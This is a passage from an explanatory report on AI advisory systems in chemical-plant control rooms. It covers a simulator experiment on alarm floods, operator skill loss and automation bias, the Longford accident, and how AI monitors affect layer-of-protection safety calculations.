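| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

In the first upset, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally keeps the pressure up while a pump draws methanol out. If the pressure drops too far, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture, so the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second upset, the nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and slow the pump in the meantime.

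The third upset begins when a temperature control in the heat recovery section fails, along with the manual control for its cooling water. The participant is supposed to call a supervisor, who explains that only an outside operator can repair the fault and tells the participant to attend only to the reactor alarm. The participant then has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute while other alarms flood in.

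### How the AI chose its advice

The AI combined two methods, which Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. An influence diagram, a network of probabilities built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, estimates how likely each fault is. It then scores each possible response:

expected value of an action = Σ P(fault given the readings) × value of the action if that fault is present.

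Suppose the tank pressure is falling, with an 80 percent chance that the automatic control has failed and a 20 percent chance that the nitrogen supply has. (The figures are illustrative.) Adjusting the valve by hand scores 10 points in the first case and 0 in the second, while switching to the backup scores 4 in the first and 10 in the second. Weighted by probability, adjusting the valve scores 8 and switching scores 5.2, so the AI recommends the valve. If opening the valve doesn't increase the flow, the chance of a supply failure might rise to 90 percent. The scores then become 1 and 9.4, and the AI recommends the backup instead.

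Some steps need an exact setting, such as how far to open the valve. A second program supplies it using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used to control the column at Yokkaichi. The researchers trained a separate version of the program for each fault. As a safeguard, the screen shows the setting only if it falls within the range the influence diagram recommends. Otherwise, it shows only the range.

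The system shows a probable cause and a shortened procedure in a suggestion box, often before the first alarm. The participant clicks to accept the suggestion and then carries it out, so the system is advisory. Its designers had prepared it for all three upsets, so the experiment can't show how it would handle a combination of faults they had not foreseen.

### Faster in simple upsets, but not in the flood

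*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest comparison, based on 87 of the participants. Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the AI advice. In the first two upsets, the AI group reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms, and these differences were statistically significant. Early warning probably explains much of this, because people could act before the trouble spread. But the share of people who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in either upset.

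During the alarm flood, the group with AI advice acknowledged significantly more alarms than the group without it, but the other nine measures showed no significant difference. Acknowledging more alarms is hardly an improvement in itself, and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference by chance about 40 percent of the time.

Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's probability of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression.

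| Group | Second upset, network | Second upset, regression | Flood, network | Flood, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white alarms, paper) | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| 2 (priorities, paper) | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| 3 (priorities, on screen) | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 (priorities, on screen, AI) | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The two models give different results for which group did best in the alarm flood. The regression treats the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4, so each step from one group to the next must change the odds by the same factor. This makes it difficult for the regression to represent a result in which group 2 did best. The network does not have this constraint, and its estimates are probably closer to what happened.

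Colouring the alarms by priority seems to have been the most useful aid in the flood. Group 2 failed significantly less often than group 1, a better result than the CSB's view that colour can do little for an overwhelmed operator would suggest. But the simulated plant had only 80 alarms in all, so its flood was probably much milder than Toledo's.

The researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the AI advice, so the result does not show that such advice is useless in a flood. With 21 people in each group, they would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the advice raised the success rate from 36 percent to about 77 percent.

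### Why the advice stopped helping

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) suggests one reason. During the alarm flood, the recommended cooling setting kept rising and falling, so participants had to keep adjusting it while also attending to alarms. The AI group's settings became less accurate, and its workload rose. A program can follow these changes much more easily than a person dealing with a flood.

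The researchers also watched the sessions, and Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list the errors they saw in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at once, and some skipped crucial steps while following it. Others tried to follow the suggestion and the full procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. One person pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

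During the alarm flood, some participants never called the supervisor, and none of those who did obeyed the instruction to deal only with the reactor alarm. Since a direct order from a person did not keep them away from the other alarms, a text box on a crowded screen was unlikely to.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. The upset with the alarm flood always came last, took place in a different part of the plant and included a broken manual control. Nobody faced the same fault without the flood, so the extra alarms may not have been the main difficulty.

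### Workload and situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the plant, what it means and what will happen next. The researchers measured it with a questionnaire after each upset and with questions from an observer during it. The observer asked participants which alarm mattered most, why it had sounded and what would change after their action. Participants also rated their workload, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

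Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without AI advice. Averaged over the process upsets, those with the advice reported a lower workload, but their situation awareness was also lower on both measures. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness rose, but their detailed results point the other way. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report that awareness may fall as people come to depend on the advice.

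The evidence for this loss of awareness is weaker than it looks, because the two groups answered partly different questions at different times. The observers asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about, sometimes as early as the second minute, while the other participants usually had until the sixth. Still, AI support could plausibly make operators faster but less aware, because a person can carry out a shortened procedure without working out why it should succeed.

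### Predicting who will fail

Control systems already log when operators acknowledge alarms, open displays and move valves. The 2025 analysis tested whether these logs could predict failure. The network model was right in 89.5 percent of test cases and identified 78 percent of the failures. Predicting success for everyone would have been right in 72 percent of cases, so the model was useful, but its accuracy is less impressive than it first appears.

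The number of alarms was the best predictor in the network model, followed by the type of upset. How quickly a person made the first move had no predictive value. This is a reason not to judge AI support mainly by reaction time, the measure on which it did very well in the first two upsets.

The model could not yet give a live warning, because it used totals for the whole session. An operator who is losing control of the plant also causes more alarms, so a high alarm count may result from failure as much as predict it. When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires, the awareness score became the strongest predictor, but participants completed the awareness questionnaire afterwards, when they may have known how the upset had ended.

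Abbas and colleagues report that a model that updates every second predicted failures during the alarm flood with 95.8 percent accuracy, in some cases well in advance. They identified which of the model's internal states indicated failure by comparing them with the known outcomes, so the model still needs to be tested on new people. If it passes, a control room could use it to call a second operator when the first is losing control, with or without an AI monitor.

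### Students and working operators

The students had probably never handled a real upset, and they had less than an hour to learn the plant. They may benefit more from step-by-step advice than experienced operators would, and they need longer to diagnose a fault without it. But they knew that something would go wrong within minutes, while a board operator may have had a quiet screen for hours, so the sessions probably understate how hard it is to notice a problem on a night shift. The 18-minute sessions also cannot show whether people lose skills over months of relying on an AI.

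An earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, described by Abbas and colleagues, has the same limitation. In it, 32 graduate students used software to find the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The software cut both errors and decision time by a quarter. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether the students understood the event any better.

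Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, had eleven qualified console operators handle an upset on a realistic simulator. They compared an unrationalised alarm system, a rationalised one and one with state-based alarms, each with and without an automated response. They measured workload and how much material the plant lost to its flare. Flare loss is a better measure of success than speed, since a quick response may still waste product or make the upset worse. But with eleven people spread over six combinations, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

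Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes what appears to be the same study, set in the cold section of an ethylene plant. The study was designed to test whether operators need better alarms or fewer tasks. The formaldehyde experiment could not test this, because participants had to carry out every step themselves even with the AI.

Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a study at Sasol's synthetic fuel complex in Secunda, South Africa, in which 45 working operators each faced six simulated alarm floods. They had to say where the problem was, which alarms mattered most and what had caused them. Scoring these answers separately from any action the operators took would suit a test of AI monitors well, because it could show whether an operator had understood the plant or merely followed the AI's instructions.

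### What an operator must do when the AI hands over

The participants in the formaldehyde experiment were in charge from the start. When an AI that has been controlling the plant hands a problem to the operator, the operator has more to catch up on. The operator must notice the call, learn the state of the plant, find out what the AI has already changed, diagnose the problem and act.

Operators can take time to notice even a blinking button, as the missed suggestions in the experiment show. They also need to know what the AI has changed, because its actions alter the symptoms. If the feed to a column is low, a pump may have failed, or the AI may have cut the feed to protect a vessel downstream. An operator who does not know which of these happened might undo the AI's only useful action.

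As an illustration, suppose a plant is 15 minutes from a trip. An AI that tries to fix the problem for 6 minutes before calling the operator leaves 9 minutes to respond, while one that calls after a minute, before it has changed anything, leaves 14.

| Step | Minutes if the AI calls after 6 | Minutes if the AI calls after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the call and stop other work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learn the state of the plant | 2 | 2 |
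| Learn what the AI has changed | 1.5 | 0 |
| Diagnose | 3 | 3 |
| Act | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the plant to respond | 2 | 2 |
| **Total needed** | **10** | **8.5** |
| **Time left before the trip** | **9** | **14** |
| **Margin** | **−1** | **5.5** |

With the later call, the operator runs out of time even without making a mistake. The operator loses the six minutes the AI used and also needs time to learn what it did.

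The experiment is a rough check on these figures. Observers usually questioned participants at about the 6th minute, while they were handling the alarm, and at about the 12th, after they had acted. The table also allows six minutes for learning the plant's state, diagnosing and acting. But the participants had watched the plant from the start and had a procedure for the fault, so an operator called in to handle a rare combination would probably need longer.

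### When the AI should call

A fixed limit, such as three attempts or six minutes, makes a poor escalation threshold because it ignores how fast the plant is deteriorating. A better rule works back from the trip:

latest time to call = time until the trip − time the operator needs − allowance for error.

If the operator needs 10 minutes and the trip is 15 minutes away, the AI has at most 5 minutes to call the operator. If it has overestimated the time and the trip is only 11 minutes away, it has 1 minute. An AI that can't identify the fault also can't estimate the time to the trip well, which is a good reason to call at once.

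If the AI called the operator early about every disturbance, it would recreate the alarm flood. Suppose a power dip disturbs 30 parts of a plant within ten minutes, and the AI could settle 24 of the disturbances if it had six minutes for each. If it calls about each one after a minute, the operator receives 30 calls in about ten minutes, which is three times the flood threshold, and 24 of them are unnecessary. If it waits, the operator receives only six calls, but they require an hour of work in total, and nine minutes remain to deal with each.

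The AI could reduce this conflict by calling first about the disturbances with the least time left and the worst consequences. If only 4 of the 30 could trip the plant within 15 minutes, it could call about those immediately and keep working on the others. It could also report disturbances with the same cause in one message. But both methods depend on a correct diagnosis, and the AI is most likely to misdiagnose a rare combination.

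The AI could also slow the problem down when it calls the operator. In a vessel that is filling up, halving the difference between the flows in and out doubles the time until it is full. If the AI did this after one minute, the operator would have 28 minutes left instead of 14. The plant's owners would have to accept some lost production from flow cuts that later proved unnecessary. For some faults, such as the loss of condenser cooling at the simulated Imperial plant, there may be no single action that helps enough.

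After watching the sessions, Amazu and colleagues recommend that an AI delay its suggestions so that operators try their own judgement first. This could help operators keep thinking about the plant, but hiding the AI's findings entirely would remove the early warning that probably helped most in the simple upsets. A reasonable compromise is to announce at once that something is wrong and where, and to show the recommended action when the operator asks for it.

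### Wrong advice and missed faults

The formaldehyde experiment did not test whether participants would follow wrong advice or miss what the AI did not report, the two forms of automation bias. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as the best possible and counted any departure from them as an error by the participant, so someone who followed the AI blindly would have scored well.

The evidence on whether operators check AI advice is indirect and mixed. Eye-tracking showed that participants given AI advice looked more at the suggestion box than at the full procedure, which suggests that many did not check one against the other. Yet Amazu and colleagues observed that many participants preferred the ordinary procedures, and that some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Operators are always short of time in an alarm flood, so those who check advice carefully in normal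 conditions may stop checking during a flood, when the advice is least reliable.

Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at six people in the AI group. The one most familiar with the industry relied on the on-screen procedures, and the one least familiar relied on the AI's suggestions alone. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but if it held in real plants, the operators least able to recognise bad advice would be the most likely to follow it. The person who relied on the procedures failed and afterwards gave the AI a high trust rating. Abbas and colleagues take this to mean that the participant thought the AI's advice would have worked better. That belief was sensible in an experiment where the AI was right, but it could make a person less careful when the AI is wrong.

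No participant in the formaldehyde experiment faced a fault that the AI had failed to detect. The 2003 case of FirstEnergy's operators, who trusted their alarm software while it was silent, is still stronger evidence about missed faults than anything in these experiments.

Researchers could test both forms by occasionally making the AI give wrong advice or stay silent during a fault. A small group would give only a rough answer. If 6 of 21 people followed a wrong recommendation, the true share could plausibly be between 14 and 50 percent. The errors would also have to be rare, because people who often see an AI fail soon learn to check it. With one error in 20 upsets of 15 minutes each, every participant would need five hours in the simulator to encounter one error.

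## How operators lose skills they do not use

The formaldehyde experiment could not show how months of working beside an AI affect an operator. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a plant can leave its operators less able to do the work that remains. She was writing about ordinary automatic controllers. Her argument probably applies more strongly to an AI monitor, because it also takes over some of the diagnosis.

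### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify, and operators keep the rest. In practice, operators watch the automatic system and take over when it cannot handle a situation. Taking over requires skills they once practised all day and now hardly use.

Controlling the plant by hand is one skill operators can lose. To bring a temperature to a new target, an experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again. If the temperature then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

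Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults, because people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge thought people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, so she expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators lose skill when they rarely control the plant, yet they take over mainly when something is wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

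An operator who has not been controlling the plant also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The illustrative AI handover in the previous section allowed two minutes for this. Modern displays may have shortened the time needed, but two minutes may well be too short.

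Calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may be just as out of practice. An advisory system has the same problem, since operators who follow its advice get no practice in working things out themselves. Bainbridge also wondered whether a display could be so clear that people would learn little from it.

Her paper is mostly reasoning, supported by scattered studies, and it gives no figures for how fast skills fade. She reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Plants have since run for four decades with fewer and fewer former manual operators, so losing their skills has not made automation unworkable. But later operators still diagnosed plant upsets themselves, and an AI monitor could take away much of that practice.

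### Two weeks without practice

Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum have measured how quickly people forget how to run a simulated plant. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) describes three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. The students learned to start up a plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas.

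The simplest version had 13 steps in a fixed order. In another version, the last steps depended on which of two temperature conditions occurred. The third added a second sequence, which students had to carry out alongside the first whenever a tank level passed a limit. In all three versions, students also had to check another tank every 50 seconds.

Training took two hours in the first week and ended with four start-ups without a manual. A week later, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher of about 30 minutes. In the third week everyone started the plant again without help. The table shows the average amount of purified gas, in litres.

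| | Fixed order | Steps depend on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After training (best of four runs)** | | | |
| Group that later had no refresher | 337 | 396 | 490 |
| **Third week (first run)** | | | |
| No refresher | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Written exercises | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| One test run | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Four practice runs with the manual | 207 | 106 | 294 |

Output fell by 75, 95 and 91 percent among students who had no refresher. These figures exaggerate the forgetting because they compare each student's best of four runs with a single first attempt. Comparing the groups in the third week avoids this problem. In that week, students without a refresher made 53 to 67 percent of the possible mistakes, compared with 26 to 35 percent for those who had practised.

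Output fell most in the version where students had to choose the right steps for the conditions. In the fixed-order version, students without a refresher also checked the other tank far less often, making an average of 1.9 of the three checks after training but 0.3 two weeks later. This is worrying for control rooms, where an operator in an alarm flood has to carry out one procedure while watching for other trouble.

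Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that people lose access to such skills as other memories compete, rather than losing the skills altogether. If that is right, a short refresher should restore much of the skill, as it did in their study. But the students were novices with two hours of training. Experienced operators would probably forget more slowly, although Frank and Kluge cite evidence that job experience does not fully prevent the loss. They caution against applying their results to gaps of months or years, which is how long an operator may go between serious upsets.

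### Which refreshers worked

Practice on the simulator was the most dependable refresher. Across the three experiments combined, students who practised made significantly fewer mistakes than those who took a test. The test group had one chance to start the plant, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. Frank and Kluge still suggest that a test may be the most worthwhile choice because it takes less time. In the version with temperature conditions, the test group produced more than the practice group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

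The written exercises asked students to put steps in order, fill in gaps and find errors. When the steps depended on temperature, students who did these exercises produced almost nothing two weeks after training. A questionnaire would probably do little to refresh plant operators' memory of emergency procedures. Even practice did not work for everyone, since at least one student in every group produced no gas in the third week.

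There is less evidence from industry. *What should I do now?* describes two field studies in the chemical industry, which, unlike aviation and shipping, has no established standard for refresher training. In one, 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after rehearsing emergencies in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people made more use of teamwork skills after playing short training games at work. Both studies were small, but they agree with a wider review of research on skill decay, which showed that even minor refreshers have an effect, according to a summary by Ruhr University Bochum (2022).

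Some skills need a more realistic simulator than others. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that trainees needed a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. If operators can recognise a fault only from changes over time, they need to train on a simulator that reproduces those changes rather than on still pictures of a control panel.

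No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than specific responses. The mass balance that HSE recommended after Milford Haven is a good example, because an operator can use it without knowing in advance which valve will stick. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover the situation.

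### Cold metal at Longford

On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger broke open at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, and the escaping vapour caught fire. Two men died, eight were injured, and the state lost its natural gas supply for up to 19 days. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* describes the events, drawing heavily on the Royal Commission's investigation.

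Hot oil normally kept the exchanger at about 100°C. At about 8.20 that morning the pumps that circulated the oil tripped, but very cold liquid kept flowing from two upstream absorber vessels. Within an hour the liquid had chilled the exchanger to about −48°C. At that temperature the steel was brittle, so it could crack under a strain it would normally have withstood.

The crew spent much of the morning trying to restart the pumps. When one ran, at about 12.17, warm oil heated part of the exchanger while another part stayed cold. The uneven expansion strained a weld, which broke at about 12.25. The pressure alone would not have broken it. The crew could have prevented the accident by shutting off the cold liquid early in the morning, or by keeping warm oil out once the metal was cold.

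Neither step required quick reactions or delicate control. But most of the crew did not know that losing the oil flow was dangerous, and treated it as a production problem. They thought warming the equipment would help stop a leak in a neighbouring exchanger.

### Living with alarms

Operators at Longford were used to running equipment while its alarms were active. From 1992, the plant recovered more ethane by running the bottom of the absorbers at −20 to −25°C instead of −10°C, which regularly set off alarms. High-level alarms on the absorbers could last for hours. An operator who had run them that way the night before the accident told the Royal Commission that he saw no danger in it. At the shift change, nobody told the incoming board operator that the liquid in one absorber had risen above the range of its instrument.

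Human Factors 101 quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who put the normal load at 300 to 400 alarms a day or more. That is two to three every ten minutes, which is already poor by today's benchmarks. Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, more than twice the number at Toledo in a similar period.

So the operators had plenty of practice with alarms, but much of it misled them, because each time a high level passed without harm, it became easier to regard the next one as normal. When an alarm signalled the loss of the oil pumps at about 8.20, the board operator apparently ignored it at first. The Royal Commission thought the lack of alarm priorities might explain this.

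The habit is hard to break. ExxonMobil's much later *Sustainably improving process safety at our Longford Plants* describes cutting the stale alarms on the same plant's panel from six screens to one.

### Engineers two hours away

Until 1991, engineers worked at the Longford plant every day. Esso then moved them to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, without assessing the risk. The Royal Commission found that operators could no longer pick up engineering knowledge from informal conversations with the engineers, who lost their close familiarity with the plant.

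An Esso manager told the Commission that the move had made no difference, because a computer link gave the engineers current and past readings. But the link covered only about 30 percent of the instruments in that part of the site. The rest recorded on paper charts, which operators threw away after use. The engineers also worked mainly on specific projects, so no one regularly looked for patterns in the readings.

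The Royal Commission believed that regular checks by engineers would probably have revealed the cold absorbers, the high levels and the habit of running in alarm. A plant that relies on remote experts to support its AI monitor could have a similar problem if the experts see only what the software records and have other work to do.

### Lost skills and missing knowledge

The Longford accident is poor evidence that operators forget what they once knew, though it is often cited as a failure of operator competence. The Royal Commission blamed the company's initial and later training, none of which covered the loss of oil flow or the danger of cold metal. The crew had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford, but their normal work would not have taught them about a hazard that had not yet caused an accident there.

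At least two men seem to have recognised the danger. The judge who sentenced Esso for safety offences said that only one had, a maintenance fitter who had learned about it in the Navy and left the area just before the explosion. But at about 12.16 a production co-ordinator saw ice on the exchanger and, by his account, realised that an impact could crack metal that cold. He tried to reduce the oil flow through it, but the board operator misheard which controller he meant.

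The company had also lost knowledge it once had. An out-of-date manual known as the Red Book included an instruction to shut down the absorbers if the oil flow stopped, but didn't explain why. The current procedures didn't mention the problem. Four weeks before the explosion, the plant had lost its oil flow in a similar way, though temperatures didn't fall as low, and nobody reported it.

Exxon, Esso's parent company, disagreed about the training. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon: study might have identified Longford hazard*, its investigators judged training and procedures at Longford to be effective overall. But they accepted that a detailed hazard study would most likely have found the danger. Esso had budgeted for such a study every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out. Without it, the training could be effective for the hazards it covered and still omit this danger.

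Whether operators have forgotten a skill or were never taught it affects what kind of training would help. More practice could have restored the start-up skills of Frank and Kluge's students, who had learned the right steps. At Longford, repeating the existing course would not have taught operators what it left out. Exxon's investigators thought an automatic shutdown for low temperature might have prevented the accident. It would not have depended on anyone's memory, but someone would have had to recognise the hazard before installing it.

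### Doctors after three months with AI

The most direct evidence that working with AI can weaken a skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres who regularly used such software performed without it.

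In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of them. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so a lack of basic training cannot explain the fall.

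The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study did not assign patients to the two periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain the result. For instance, if doctors used AI mainly for patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would fall without any loss of skill. The review found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

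Researchers in Norway have since followed doctors with different levels of experience in a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Measuring both learning and deskilling matters because an AI that teaches beginners what to look for might also make experts less attentive.

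The Polish result, if it is right, may show something closer to automation bias than to the forgetting that Bainbridge described. The doctors still performed colonoscopies regularly, but they may have begun to search less actively because they expected the software to flag polyps. Board operators working alongside an AI monitor could develop the same habit, and they would also get less practice diagnosing upsets.

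### What AI could give back

AI might also help with the loss of skills it causes. A system could store what veteran operators know before they retire and give it to their successors when needed. That would help most with missing knowledge. At 8.30, when the exchanger had only begun to cool, an advisory system loaded with Esso's Red Book could have advised the crew to shut down the absorbers. A current language model could probably also have explained that some steels become brittle in the cold, a reason the book did not give.

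Someone would still have had to include a book that the company no longer used, and veterans can pass on only what they can put into words. Honeywell questions engineers where no procedure exists, which is a sensible way to collect knowledge. But the warning times Honeywell reported do not show whether a novice who uses the stored answers handles an upset any better, or can still handle one when the software has no answer.

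AI could also write training exercises for a simulator. An instructor may have time to prepare a dozen upsets, and a program could create many more variations, for example by combining a stuck valve with a misleading level reading, so operators would be less able to pass by memorising the answers. The experiments by Frank and Kluge support practice on a simulator, but they did not include exercises written by AI. Engineers would have to check that the simulated plant responds realistically, since a wrong exercise could teach operators a dangerous response. Toledo had no simulator for its crude tower and would have needed to build one first.

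### How often operators need to practise

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If this suggestion is "laughable", she wrote, the plant must provide simulator practice instead. Time at the controls would maintain operators' manual skill and give them a current picture of the plant. It would not let them practice handling upsets, which a crew can hardly create on purpose in a running refinery, so a plant with an AI monitor probably needs both manual control and simulator practice.

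The research does not yet give an interval for experienced operators. The two weeks in Frank and Kluge's experiments are probably too pessimistic a guide, and the cost of following them would be high. Suppose an operator has to stay ready for ten kinds of upset, and rehearsing each takes 30 minutes. The time needed is

10 × 0.5 hours × 4 = 20 hours a year

if the operator rehearses each one every three months, but

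10 × 0.5 hours × 26 = 130 hours a year

if it is every two weeks. The first is about half a working week and looks affordable. The second would take more than three weeks a year for every operator.

A plant could find its own interval by testing operators before each refresher instead of after it, since a test afterwards would not show how much they had forgotten. If operators tested three months after a refresher still respond correctly and in time without the AI, the plant could try four months. If many fail, it should shorten the interval for that upset. The tests would also give operators practice and show the plant which upsets they could not currently handle if the AI called them.

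## What safety rules require of an alarm response

If operators can no longer handle an upset without the AI, the plant's safety calculations may be wrong too, because many such calculations count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection. British guidance and IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, limit how much that response may count. They also set conditions for counting it, and an AI monitor can break some of them.

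### Multiplying the layers

Suppose the level controller on a drum fails dangerously once in ten years. The drum overflows only if the operator then fails to respond to the high-level alarm and the safety instrumented system also fails to close the feed valve. If the operator fails one time in ten and the safety instrumented system one time in a hundred, the drum overflows

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

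or once in 10,000 years. Engineers call this layer of protection analysis, and the fractions are the layers' probabilities of failure on demand.

The figures in the example are conventional. HSE's *Control systems* does not allow a claimed failure rate below one in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system. That is about 0.09 failures a year (8,760 hours), close to the 0.1 in the example. HSE also gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action.

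Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance from the Process Safety Leadership Group that followed the Buncefield fire, requires each layer to be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the trouble. Each layer must also be auditable and able to prevent the accident by itself, which means detecting the danger, deciding what to do and acting in time. A level sensor with an alarm is therefore only part of a layer, and the rest is the operator and a working valve.

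### How much an operator's response may count

When an alarm comes through the basic control system, the operator's response can be credited with reducing the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most. To claim more, the owner must show that the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together meet safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), the lowest grade in the standard, which covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the same limit. It also calls for extra documentation, training and testing for any alarm that the owner counts as protection against a major accident, even if the claimed reduction is within that limit.

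HSE's *Control systems* suggests that an operator might achieve a failure probability of 0.01 with exceptional care in alarm design, instructions and training, and allows for alarm systems at SIL 2, the next grade up. The Process Safety Leadership Group, following EEMUA, rules out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator. The former HSE inspector who writes Human Factors 101 followed a stricter principle, that protection against major accidents must not depend on a person responding to an alarm.

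Inspectors use HSE's guidance, which is not law, as an interpretative standard when they decide whether a British site has done enough to meet its legal duties. The guidance did not apply to the refinery at Toledo, where a 2020 hazard review had relied partly on operators responding to alarms, but the events there in 2022 show how demanding the conditions are.

| Condition for counting the response | Fuel gas drum at Toledo |
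|---|---|
| The alarm stands out from the others | It had a high priority and its own colour, but about 50 more alarms arrived before anyone acted on it |
| The operator has enough time | Naphtha filled the measured part of the drum in about seven minutes |
| Written instructions give the response | The refinery had no procedure for a high level in this drum |
| Operators practise the response | The refinery had not effectively passed on its experience of the 2019 overflow |
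| The person responding did not cause the upset | The board operators had chosen to open the valve that let the naphtha in |

The last condition alone would have ruled out credit for the operators' response under the group's simplest method, which assumes that people whose mistake started an upset will not respond correctly to the alarm that follows. A calculation that credited the operators with a tenfold reduction in risk would have been ten times too optimistic.

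"Enough time" has to cover noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out before the point of no return. The group asks analysts to estimate this with the least experienced operator in mind. It also advises caution about claiming any credit if the operator may need to consult a supervisor first.

One of its worked examples shows how the time allowed determines the alarm limit. A fuel tank is filling at 1,100 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 2.43 metres an hour. The owner has timed its crews in emergency exercises and allows them ten minutes, so the final alarm has to sound

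2.43 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.4 metres

below the level at which the tank would overfill. If an AI monitor spent six minutes on its own attempts before calling the operator, the alarm would have to be about 0.24 metres lower to leave the same ten minutes.

The guidance also warns that operators may fail more often in an emergency. If an alarm flood made them fail half the time instead of one time in ten, the drum would overflow 0.0005 times a year, five times the rate originally calculated.

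### What an AI monitor does to the calculation

Suppose an AI monitor watches the drum and misses 5 percent of dangerous events, while the operator, watching independently, misses 10 percent. Together they miss

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent.

But an operator who expects the AI to give a warning may watch less carefully. If the operator catches only half of what the AI misses, the figure is

0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5 percent,

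or five times as many. That is still better than the 10 percent the operator would miss alone, so some reliance on the AI does not make it useless. The danger is greater with rare combinations of faults. If the AI misses 30 percent of those, and the operator again catches only half of its misses, they miss 15 percent between them, and the plant would be safer without the AI.

These figures also assume that the operator acts correctly on every warning. If the operator mishandles 5 percent of the events the AI catches, the share of all events that go wrong rises from 2.5 to about 7.3 percent.

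The Process Safety Leadership Group describes a similar effect when people check each other's work. Someone who knows that a colleague will check may take less care, and the colleague may assume that an experienced person got it right. The group therefore asks what would let the checker find an error that the first person missed. An AI is well placed to find such an error if it compares the flows into and out of a vessel, but probably not if it ranks the same alarms the operator is reading.

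Shared sensors weaken independence further. Suppose the drum's level sensor fails unnoticed in 1 percent of dangerous events, and neither the AI nor the operator can detect those events without it. Even if they are otherwise independent, they now miss

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1.5 percent,

three times the original figure. If the safety instrumented system used the same sensor, all the protections would fail together in that 1 percent of events. The drum would then overflow at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, ten times the result of the first calculation, however good the AI was. Sensors and final elements, such as valves, typically account for most failures of a control system, so sharing them is a poor way to save money.

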